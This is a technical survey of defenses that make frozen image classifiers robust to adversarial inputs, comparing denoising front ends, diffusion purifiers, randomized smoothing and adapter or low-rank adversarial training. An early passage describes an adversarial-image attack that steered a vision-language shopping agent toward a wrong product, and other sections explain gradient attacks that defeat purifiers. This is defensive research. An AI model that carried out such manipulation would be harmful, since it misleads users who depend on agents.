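# Denoising front ends and internal adapters: two ways to make a frozen model robust to adversarial inputs

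## Frozen models, adversarial inputs and the two places to add a defense

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known examples, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels it after pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. The most widely studied defense retrains the classifier on adversarial inputs. This is ruled out when the model is frozen, meaning that the defender does not change its pretrained weights. The defender can still add a second network in front of the model to clean each input, or insert small trainable modules among the model's layers.

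Adversarial images can also mislead agents that use image models to make choices. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. The agent reads a rendered web page and picks one of five products. The researchers altered only the photo of one wrong product, visibly but without making the product hard to recognize, and the agent picked it on 37 of 60 pages. Because the model's weights are public, anyone who supplies pictures to such a page could prepare the same kind of photo.

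### Why the weights stay fixed

People usually leave a model unchanged because retraining it is expensive. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) says that robustly training a vision-language model from scratch on its original data is too expensive, so researchers fine-tune it on one smaller dataset instead. Even fine-tuning becomes expensive when every task needs its own run. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) calls that practice unscalable and proposes hardening the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, once and then swapping it into the larger model. This still changes the encoder's weights, so it is an alternative to freezing.

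Another reason to keep a model frozen is that several tasks may share it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents an image model with 7 billion parameters that stays frozen while different tasks, such as detecting objects or outlining them, use its output. One pass through the backbone (the shared pretrained network) can then serve several tasks, which saves a great deal of computation. If one team altered the backbone to resist attacks, every other task would receive different features, and the teams responsible for those tasks would have to test again or run a second copy of the backbone.

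A defender cannot always choose where to add a defense. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) consider a company that sells access to a classifier and wants to offer a robust version without maintaining and validating two models. They also consider that company's customer, who can only submit an image and receive labels. The customer can place a network in front of the model but cannot insert anything into it. Salman and colleagues tested this approach by placing a denoiser in front of commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

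### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

Suppose a classifier F assigns an image x to its correct class y. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, within an agreed budget ε, that makes F(x + δ) differ from y. Without a budget, the problem would be meaningless because an attacker could replace the whole image.

Researchers measure the budget in two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger images in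 a thousand classes. Lin and colleagues treat 8/255 as imperceptible, but used 64/255 in their shopping attack.

A number quoted in one of the two norms can mislead a reader who is thinking in the other. A change of 8/255 to every value of a 32 × 32 colour image has an L2 length of about 1.7. On a 224 × 224 image, the same change has a length of about 12. An L2 budget of 1.0 therefore allows only a small change to each value if the attacker spreads it over a large image, but it is enough to turn one pixel value from zero to full brightness.

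A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may be able to send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker falls between the two. In work on added defenses, "grey-box" has a narrower meaning that goes back to *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017). In this sense, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defense. This is a natural assumption when the frozen model can be downloaded publicly and the defense is private.

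A grey-box figure measures protection only while the attacker doesn't know about the defense. Guo and colleagues cleaned images by methods such as image quilting, which rebuilds a picture out of small patches from unattacked photos, and their strongest defenses kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then designed an attack around the defense, and accuracy under the strongest of those methods fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. An attack like this, which uses knowledge of the defense and optimizes through all of it, is called an adaptive attack. Recent models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimizing through the compression raised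 it back to 53.3%.

### Finding attacks and training against them

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard search for a perturbation. The attacker starts at x or at a random point close by, computes how the model's loss L (its error on the correct answer) changes with each pixel value, and moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has left the budget, the attacker clips it back to the edge. Then the cycle repeats, often 20 times or more. For an L-infinity budget, one step is

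x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the clipping.

PGD can fail to find attacks that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of these failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when a model is extremely confident. They propose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein tested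 more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper reported. They offered it as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. A better attack could lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack within the same budget. Clean accuracy is the defended system's accuracy on unattacked inputs.

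Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average loss (E) over the data as low as possible under those changes. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked versions. With seven PGD steps, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, every update needs seven additional forward and backward passes through the network, which explains much of the extra computation.

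Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Results have improved a good deal since, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks trained adversarially sometimes predicted one class for every input, so robustness seems to require more capacity than clean accuracy does. It is less clear how far this applies to a small module attached to a large frozen backbone, since the backbone has capacity of its own.

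### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Robust accuracy depends on which attacks were run. Randomized smoothing removes that dependence for L2 perturbations up to a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier around any existing one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the copies through the original classifier and returns the most frequent class.

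Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the top class, and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

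This is because shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap so much that the class frequencies cannot change much. With two classes, the worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the top class's probability drops from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, it reaches one half when ‖δ‖ is 0.64, since 0.64/0.5 is 1.28, and beyond that point the majority may flip. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier apart from the two probabilities, so it applies equally to a frozen model with a network in front of it and to one with modules inside.

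Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on pA. They then set pB to one minus that bound. The procedure abstains if the bound does not exceed one half, and a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while making a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds.

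Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. More noise gives larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. Their best model for radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had 67% clean accuracy, while the best for radius 3.0 used σ = 1.0 and had 44%. For a given system and norm, the true accuracy under worst-case attack is at least the certified accuracy, up to the small error probability, and at most the robust accuracy.

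### Why a model trained on clean images fails under noise

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on all of them has a typical L2 length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Cohen and colleagues note that natural images and their noised versions have virtually disjoint support, so a classifier trained only on clean images has seen no examples of the noisy copies on which smoothing takes its vote. Its predictions on these copies either scatter across classes, which lowers pA and shrinks the radius, or settle on a wrong class, so that the system misclassifies the image.

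Salman and colleagues tested smoothing on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With smoothing, the ordinary pretrained version had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, while the same architecture trained on noised images reached 52%.

A frozen model can't be trained that way, so both kinds of added defense are meant to recover the missing 48 points by other means. A denoiser turns each noisy copy back into something like the clean images the model was trained on. Adapters and low-rank updates instead change the model's internal computation so that it can classify the noisy copy directly. The same choice arises without smoothing, where the defense has to remove or tolerate the attacker's perturbation instead of added noise.

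### The two options and how to compare them

Salman and colleagues train a denoiser D and leave the model F unchanged, so the system computes F(D(x)). *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) leaves the input unchanged and, in one version, adds a trainable low-rank product BA to some of the model's weight matrices W0.

| | Front end | Low-rank update |
|---|---|---|
| What the system computes | F(D(x)) | F(x), with weights W0 + BA in place of W0 |
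| Trainable part | The weights of D | The small matrices B and A |
| Fixed part | All of F | The original weights W0 |
| Under randomized smoothing | A vote over F(D(x + noise)) | A vote over the updated F(x + noise) |
| Access to the inside of F | Optional | Necessary |

Robustness is one of four measures that matter when choosing between a denoising front end and an internal adapter. It means certified accuracy at a stated radius or robust accuracy under a stated attack. A result under a grey-box attack for one design is not comparable to one under an adaptive attack for the other.

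A defense can reduce the number of trainable parameters, the time and memory needed for training, or the time per answer without reducing the others. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that on ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, adversarial training of the full model took 1.118 seconds per step, while low-rank training, which updates fewer parameters, took 1.629 seconds and used slightly less memory. The time per answer matters more with smoothing, because any time the defense adds to one pass is added again for every noisy copy of the input.

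The useful figure for clean accuracy is the loss, which is the undefended model's accuracy minus the defended system's, both on unattacked inputs. Lin and colleagues call this the "clean cost". Finally, reuse is how much of the training still works when the classifier or its weights change. A denoiser D trained for one classifier may or may not work in front of another, and adapter matrices B and A that fit one set of weights may be useless once the provider releases the next version of the model.

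## How a denoising front end is built and trained

A denoising front end takes an image and returns an image of the same size, so it fits in front of any frozen model that accepts images. Designs differ mainly in their training loss. Some compare the pixels of the clean and denoised images, which doesn't involve the frozen classifier. Others compare the classifier's responses to the two images, or train the denoiser on attacks against the denoiser and classifier together. More recent front ends skip this training and reuse an existing diffusion model built to generate images.

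### Reconstructing the pixels

The trainer takes a clean image x, adds a disturbance δ, passes the result through the denoiser D and penalizes any difference from x. With mean squared error (MSE), the loss is

L_MSE = E [ ‖D(x + δ) − x‖² ]

For randomized smoothing, δ is Gaussian noise with the chosen σ. The trainer can draw unlimited amounts of it and needs no labels or attacks. A front end meant to stop attacks without smoothing has to learn from attacked images. To make these, Liao, Liang and colleagues started with 30,000 ImageNet photos in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They attacked three classifiers, separately and jointly, using a one-step gradient attack and repeated versions of it. This produced 210,000 training images with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

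Liao and colleagues' denoiser is a U-net, a network that shrinks the image in stages to capture its broad structure and then enlarges it again. Side connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size. The network estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. Liao and colleagues compared it with a plain autoencoder, which has no side connections and has to reconstruct the whole image. They placed each in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 76.7% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell to 58.3% with the autoencoder and to 75.3% with the U-net.

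### Why a small pixel error can still flip the label

The U-net removed most of the perturbation but did not improve the classifier's accuracy. With attacks of size 16/255, the average pixel distance from the clean image was 0.0437 before denoising and 0.0164 afterwards. Inception v3 classified 14.4% of the attacked images correctly without the U-net and 13.8% with it. The autoencoder raised accuracy to 36.7%, even though it left an average pixel distance of 0.0360, more than twice that of the U-net.

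The classifier's answer depends on the pattern of the error left after denoising as well as its size. For example, a single output might be a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, with all weights equal in magnitude. If the denoiser leaves an error of size c in every value, with random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum typically changes by c times the weight's magnitude times √150,528 (about 388). If the sign of every error matches the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the factor is 150,528. The MSE is the same in both cases, but the output moves 388 times as far in the second. An attacker chooses the signs to match, and a denoiser that only shrinks the perturbation leaves them matched.

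A deep network repeats this effect from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues measured it by comparing the output f_l of each layer l for the denoised image x̂ and the clean image x:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

With a denoiser trained on the pixel loss, the error was small in the early layers but grew steadily. At the top layer, it was almost as large as for the attacked image without denoising, and much larger than for an image with random noise.

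### Matching the classifier's outputs

Liao and colleagues therefore moved the loss from the pixels to the top of the classifier. For an attacked image x*, their guided denoiser minimizes

L = ‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖

where the norm is the sum of absolute differences. In one version, f_l is the last convolutional layer. In another, it is the logits, the class scores that the network computes just before turning them into probabilities. A third version uses the ordinary classification loss and therefore needs true labels. In all three, the trainer keeps the classifier's weights fixed but computes gradients back through its layers to update D. That requires access to the classifier's weights.

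The change of loss made a very large difference with the same U-net:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No front end | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| True labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

These results are grey-box because Liao and colleagues computed the attacks on classifiers without the denoiser. They call the attacks white-box but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. In this setting, the method also worked against attacks computed on a classifier not used in training, with the logit-trained denoiser giving 72.2% accuracy at 16/255. A system with four guided denoisers, each in front of its own classifier, came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on adversarial defenses.

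"Denoiser" is a slightly misleading name for a network trained with this loss. The logit-trained network's output images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images it received. The network tended to subtract more than the whole perturbation and add changes of its own that made the image easier to classify. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which maps how purifiers respond to small input changes, similarly reports that purifiers more often weakened or redirected a perturbation than restored the original response.

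For denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues used a related loss, which they call the stability loss:

L_stab = E [ CE( F(D(x + δ)), f(x) ) ]

Here δ is Gaussian noise, f(x) is the class that the frozen classifier F assigns to the clean image, and CE is cross-entropy. The targets are the classifier's own predictions, so training needs no labels. If the classifier mislabels a clean image, the denoiser learns to preserve the mistake. The certificate is valid whichever loss is used, but a better loss gives the correct class a larger share of the vote, which increases the certified radius.

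Salman and colleagues tested this with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The stability loss generally gave higher certified accuracy than MSE when they had access to the classifier. For ResNet-50 at radius 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33%, recovering 29 of the 48 missing points. When they could only query ResNet-50, they still reached 31%, so access to the classifier's weights added only two points in that test. The denoising itself caused the larger loss, which grew with the noise. Certified accuracy was 14% at radius 1.0 and 6% at radius 1.5.

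### Training against attacks on the whole system

Liao and colleagues prepared their attacked images before training began, so none of those attacks took the denoiser into account. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can exploit its weaknesses as well as the classifier's. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a denoiser and classifier together and found that denoising increased the attacked images' average distance from the clean images from 7.51 to 18.68.

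Adversarial training offers a remedy, provided that the attack runs through both networks while the trainer updates only the first. Norouzzadeh, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Robustification of Pre-Trained Classifiers*, trained an image-to-image network in front of a pretrained classifier in this way. They combined a loss on the fidelity of the reconstructed image with a loss on the performance of the whole system under attack. In the notation used here, an objective with those two parts is

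min over φ of E [ L( F(D_φ(x + δ)), y ) + λ · ‖D_φ(x + δ) − x‖ ]

where φ denotes the denoiser's weights, λ sets the balance between the two parts, and the trainer finds δ afresh for each batch by attacking F(D_φ(x)). Norouzzadeh and colleagues reached higher empirical accuracy than denoised smoothing, without having to classify many noisy copies of each input. In exchange, they gave up the certificate.

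Zhou and colleagues spell out such a loss in more detail. For each batch, they search for the perturbation within the budget that most changes an internal layer of the classifier. They then update the denoiser to reduce three quantities:

- the pixel distance between the denoised image and the clean one;
- a classification loss, −log p_y − log(1 − p_k), where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_k that of the most likely wrong class;
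- the difference between the classifier's internal features for the attacked and clean images, with more weight on clean images to which the system gives a low probability of the correct class.

In the ablation, removing either of the last two terms significantly reduced robustness. Removing the pixel term mainly hurt the denoiser's performance when it was placed in front of other classifiers.

Their frozen classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which on its own had 44.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the new denoiser in front, accuracy was 43.3% under attacks through both networks. Three earlier denoisers, including one trained with Liao and colleagues' method, lowered it to between 16% and 19%. Joint training thus avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss caused by the earlier denoisers, but it did not make the already robust classifier more robust. It could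 do more for an ordinary frozen classifier, which has almost no robustness to lose, and Norouzzadeh and colleagues worked on that case.

### Purifying with a diffusion model in many steps

A diffusion model learns to generate images by undoing noise. During training, it receives clean images mixed with different amounts of Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the time t runs from 0 to 1, α_t falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture gradually disappears into noise. The model learns to predict the noise from x_t and t. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

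Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a front end called DiffPure, without training anything. They put the attacked image in place of x, add noise up to a chosen time t*, and then run the model backwards from t* to 0 before passing the result to the classifier. The backward run follows the equation

dx = −½ β(t) · [ x + 2 s(x, t) ] dt + √β(t) dw

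where β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, dw is fresh random noise, and s(x, t) is the model's estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable. A computer solves this in many small steps, each of which needs another pass through the diffusion model.

The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation while leaving enough of the picture to rebuild. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move apart as the noise increases. They also derived a bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound equals the size of the attack when t* is 0 and increases with t*, which is a good reason to keep t* small, but it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. They therefore chose t* empirically, using 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 0.15 for ImageNet with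 4/255.

With a Wide-ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.6% under AutoAttack, measured on 512 images. The best adversarially trained model of the same architecture, without extra data, had 65.2% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training. DiffPure was also more robust across several kinds of attack, because it wasn't tuned to any one of them. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it scored 70.0% against L-infinity attacks, 70.9% against L2 attacks and 55.0% against attacks that bend the image slightly. A network trained only on L-infinity attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% against the same three.

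Later work has revised these robust accuracies downwards. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attacks which compute gradients through the full denoising chain can break such defenses. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random backward process with an equivalent deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They attribute the difference to the protective effect of randomness. Some of it could also come from the difficulty of attacking a random system, in which case a stronger attack would narrow the gap.

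### Denoising in one step

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, went back to denoised smoothing and used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to the image without shrinking the image itself, whereas the diffusion model expects an image scaled by √α_t. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α_t gives the picture the right scale and the noise a standard deviation of √α_t · σ. The model expects √(1 − α_t) at time t, so the two match when

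σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

The defender picks the t that satisfies this equation. The diffusion model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so any σ stated on the usual scale from 0 to 1 must be doubled. A σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5, which requires an α_t of 0.8, since (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.5².

The model then predicts the noise once. Writing ε̂ for this prediction and rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

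x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂ ) / √α_t

Carlini and colleagues pass this estimate, x̂, directly to the classifier, whereas an image generator would mix it with fresh noise and repeat the process at a slightly lower noise level. They denoise and classify 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 image, then calculate the certified radius from the votes.

The improvement over the denoisers of 2020 was large at every radius in common:

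| Dataset and L2 radius | Certified accuracy, Salman and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 33% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 14% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 6% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 56% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 41% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 28% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 19% | 32.1% |

Some of the improvement came from stronger classifiers. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues also replaced ResNet-50 with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy, and they did not report results for the diffusion model with the old classifier. Their CIFAR-10 results can be used to roughly separate the effects of the denoiser and the classifier. At radius 0.5, the diffusion model reached 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and 63.0% with a vision transformer pretrained on more data. About two thirds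 of the 22-point gain therefore came without the stronger transformer, although the classifier still differed from the ResNet-110 used in the earlier experiments.

Part of the denoiser's advantage comes from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise and tested each with the same frozen vision transformer. On images with σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the standard full range. The single-level model also did poorly at other levels, with 14.5% accuracy at σ = 0.25. A defender using single-level denoisers would therefore have to train one for each σ, instead of using one full-range diffusion model for all of them.

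One step worked better than the full process, even though the full process produces sharper pictures. Carlini and colleagues point out that the first step already has all the available information about the original image. Each later step adds new noise, and the model fills the gaps with plausible detail that may belong to another class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate from step to step. But the random noise does more harm than the number of steps. When Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic method that calls the model 35 times, the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on noisy images at σ = 0.5 rose from 64.0% to 73.0%. The vision transformer gained only 1.5 points, so the extra passes help much less when the classifier already handles blurry images well.

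### Purifiers of 2025 and 2026

Newer designs build on DiffPure and one-step denoising, and many try to choose the amount of noise more carefully. *NADD* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more noise removes more of the attack but makes the model more likely to rebuild an image of the wrong class. SSNI replaces the shared t* with a separate noise level for each input. It sets that level from the magnitude of the diffusion model's score, s(x, t) in DiffPure's backward equation, as *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) explains. Other recent image purifiers include ADBM and LoRID from 2025 and *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which aims to preserve the picture's meaning.

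Diffusion-based purifiers also exist for audio and text. AudioPure applies DiffPure's procedure to sound recordings. DAP, a purifier for systems that verify a speaker's identity, adds no noise and runs the backward process directly on the attacked recording. It therefore needs a large set of attacked recordings for training, so it loses one of the main advantages of using a ready-made diffusion model. DiffuseDef and MaskPure purify text.

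Newer purifiers still vary widely in how well they protect a model. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues compared several on their shopping agent's inputs. Clean accuracy was 90% to 92% with the standard versions of DC-4, SSNI and DiffCAP. In a grey-box test on 60 attacked pages, accuracy was 87.5% with DC-4, 56.7% with SSNI and 28% to 30% with four variants of DiffCAP.

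## How adapters and low-rank updates are trained for robustness

Defenders usually train adapters and low-rank updates on adversarial images. The resulting models range from nearly as robust as fully retrained ones to far less robust, and researchers only partly understand why.

### What the defender inserts

The standard adapter is a small network with a narrow middle, or bottleneck, that sits after one of the model's layers. It takes the layer's output h, a list of d numbers, and computes

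h′ = h + W_up · φ( W_down · h )

The down-projection W_down compresses the d numbers to a much smaller number, m. The nonlinearity φ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The up-projection W_up expands the result back to d numbers. Because the adapter adds its output to h (a residual connection), it only has to learn a correction. W_up usually starts at or near zero, so the model at first behaves almost exactly as it did without the adapter. With d = 768, the width of ViT-B, and m = 64, the two matrices together have 98,304 weights.

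A low-rank update, or LoRA, corrects an existing weight matrix W0 instead of adding a layer:

h = W0 x + B A x

If W0 is a d × k matrix, then A is r × k and B is d × r, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B spreads them over the d outputs. This resembles an adapter without the nonlinearity. Because it is linear, the trainer can add BA to W0 after training. The disadvantage is that the correction can move the output in only r directions, whatever the input.

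*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual starting point, with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. The gradient for A is zero at the start, so the first step changes only B. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. A low learning rate is a particular problem here because A hardly changes until B has grown.

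LoRA training on ViT-B typically adapts three attention matrices and two larger feed-forward matrices in each of the 12 layers. At rank 32, LoRA adds 49,152 trainable weights to each attention matrix, which has 589,824 frozen weights, and 122,880 to each feed-forward matrix. The added weights total 4.72 million, equal to 5.5% of the model's 85.2 million weights.

Learned prompt tokens are trainable vectors that the defender adds to a transformer's input sequence of image patches or words. The attention layers combine them with the real input, so they can change the model's computation while all its weights stay fixed.

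### The training loop

The objective is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, except that the trainer may only change A and B:

min over A, B of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(W0 + BA, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the trainer

1. runs PGD against the current model, including the inserted modules as they stand, to find a perturbation for each image;
2. passes the attacked images through the same model and computes the loss on the correct labels;
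3. computes the gradient of that loss for the inserted parameters and takes one step to reduce it, leaving W0 unchanged;
4. starts again with the next batch and a new attack, because the old perturbations may not fool the updated model.

*FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten PGD steps per batch and trains only on attacked images. Each step requires the gradient with respect to the pixels, which means backpropagating through every frozen layer, so freezing the weights doesn't reduce the computation the attack needs.

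Training for randomized smoothing, as with the adapters of Fu and Wang, replaces the attack with random Gaussian noise. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so training doesn't have to search for a perturbation and needs only one forward and one backward pass per batch.

In adversarial training, the attack in step 1 has to include the inserted module. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) save time on this step by perturbing features inside the backbone instead of pixels, so PGD only has to run through the later layers. On CIFAR-10, a training batch took 0.444 seconds, compared with 1.862 seconds for ordinary adversarial training. Their adapter is a pair of small autoencoders, one for features that stay reliable under attack and one for features an attacker can exploit. They keep only the first in the finished system.

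During training, however, the attack follows the backbone's own path to the output and bypasses the adapter. With an ordinary frozen backbone and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 92.8% when the attacker knew only the backbone, but 2.5% when the attacker also knew the adapter. Wu and colleagues suggest encrypting the adapter. The denoisers that Liao and colleagues trained on prepared attacks have the same weakness, so moving the defense inside the model does not remove that weakness.

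### LoRA compared with full adversarial fine-tuning

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, published by Wang, Ding and Wang in October 2026, has the most recent direct comparison. They started with three transformers pretrained on ImageNet (ViT-B, the smaller ViT-S, and Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows) and trained them adversarially on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 40 epochs. They updated each model in four ways:

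- Full fine-tuning changes every weight.
- LoRA uses rank 32.
- LNLoRA, a design from Yuan and colleagues, computes W0x + BA·LN(x), where LN is a trainable layer normalization that rescales the input. Yuan and colleagues added it because adversarial and ordinary training produced very different normalization weights in ViT-B.
- SAFT, the new method, inserts nothing. It spends one epoch of adversarial training adding up the size of each weight's gradient, selects the 5% of weights with the largest totals, and then trains only those.

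SAFT does not strictly keep the model frozen, since it overwrites some of the original weights. It is still a useful comparison because it trains even fewer parameters than LoRA. All accuracies are percentages:

| Model | Method | Trainable weights | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Full | 85.2M | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 4.7M | 79.51 | 41.58 | 38.63 |
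| ViT-B | LNLoRA | 4.8M | 79.59 | 41.79 | 39.07 |
| ViT-B | SAFT | 3.1M | 82.55 | 44.41 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S | Full | 21.4M | 83.09 | 42.60 | 40.53 |
| ViT-S | LoRA | 1.1M | 75.57 | 38.50 | 34.97 |
| ViT-S | LNLoRA | 1.1M | 75.09 | 38.47 | 35.36 |
| ViT-S | SAFT | 0.8M | 78.13 | 41.49 | 38.47 |
| Swin-B | Full | 85.9M | 72.00 | 39.03 | 35.92 |
| Swin-B | LoRA | 5.9M | 67.29 | 33.38 | 29.85 |
| Swin-B | LNLoRA | 5.9M | 67.30 | 33.42 | 29.84 |
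| Swin-B | SAFT | 4.1M | 67.37 | 37.05 | 33.20 |

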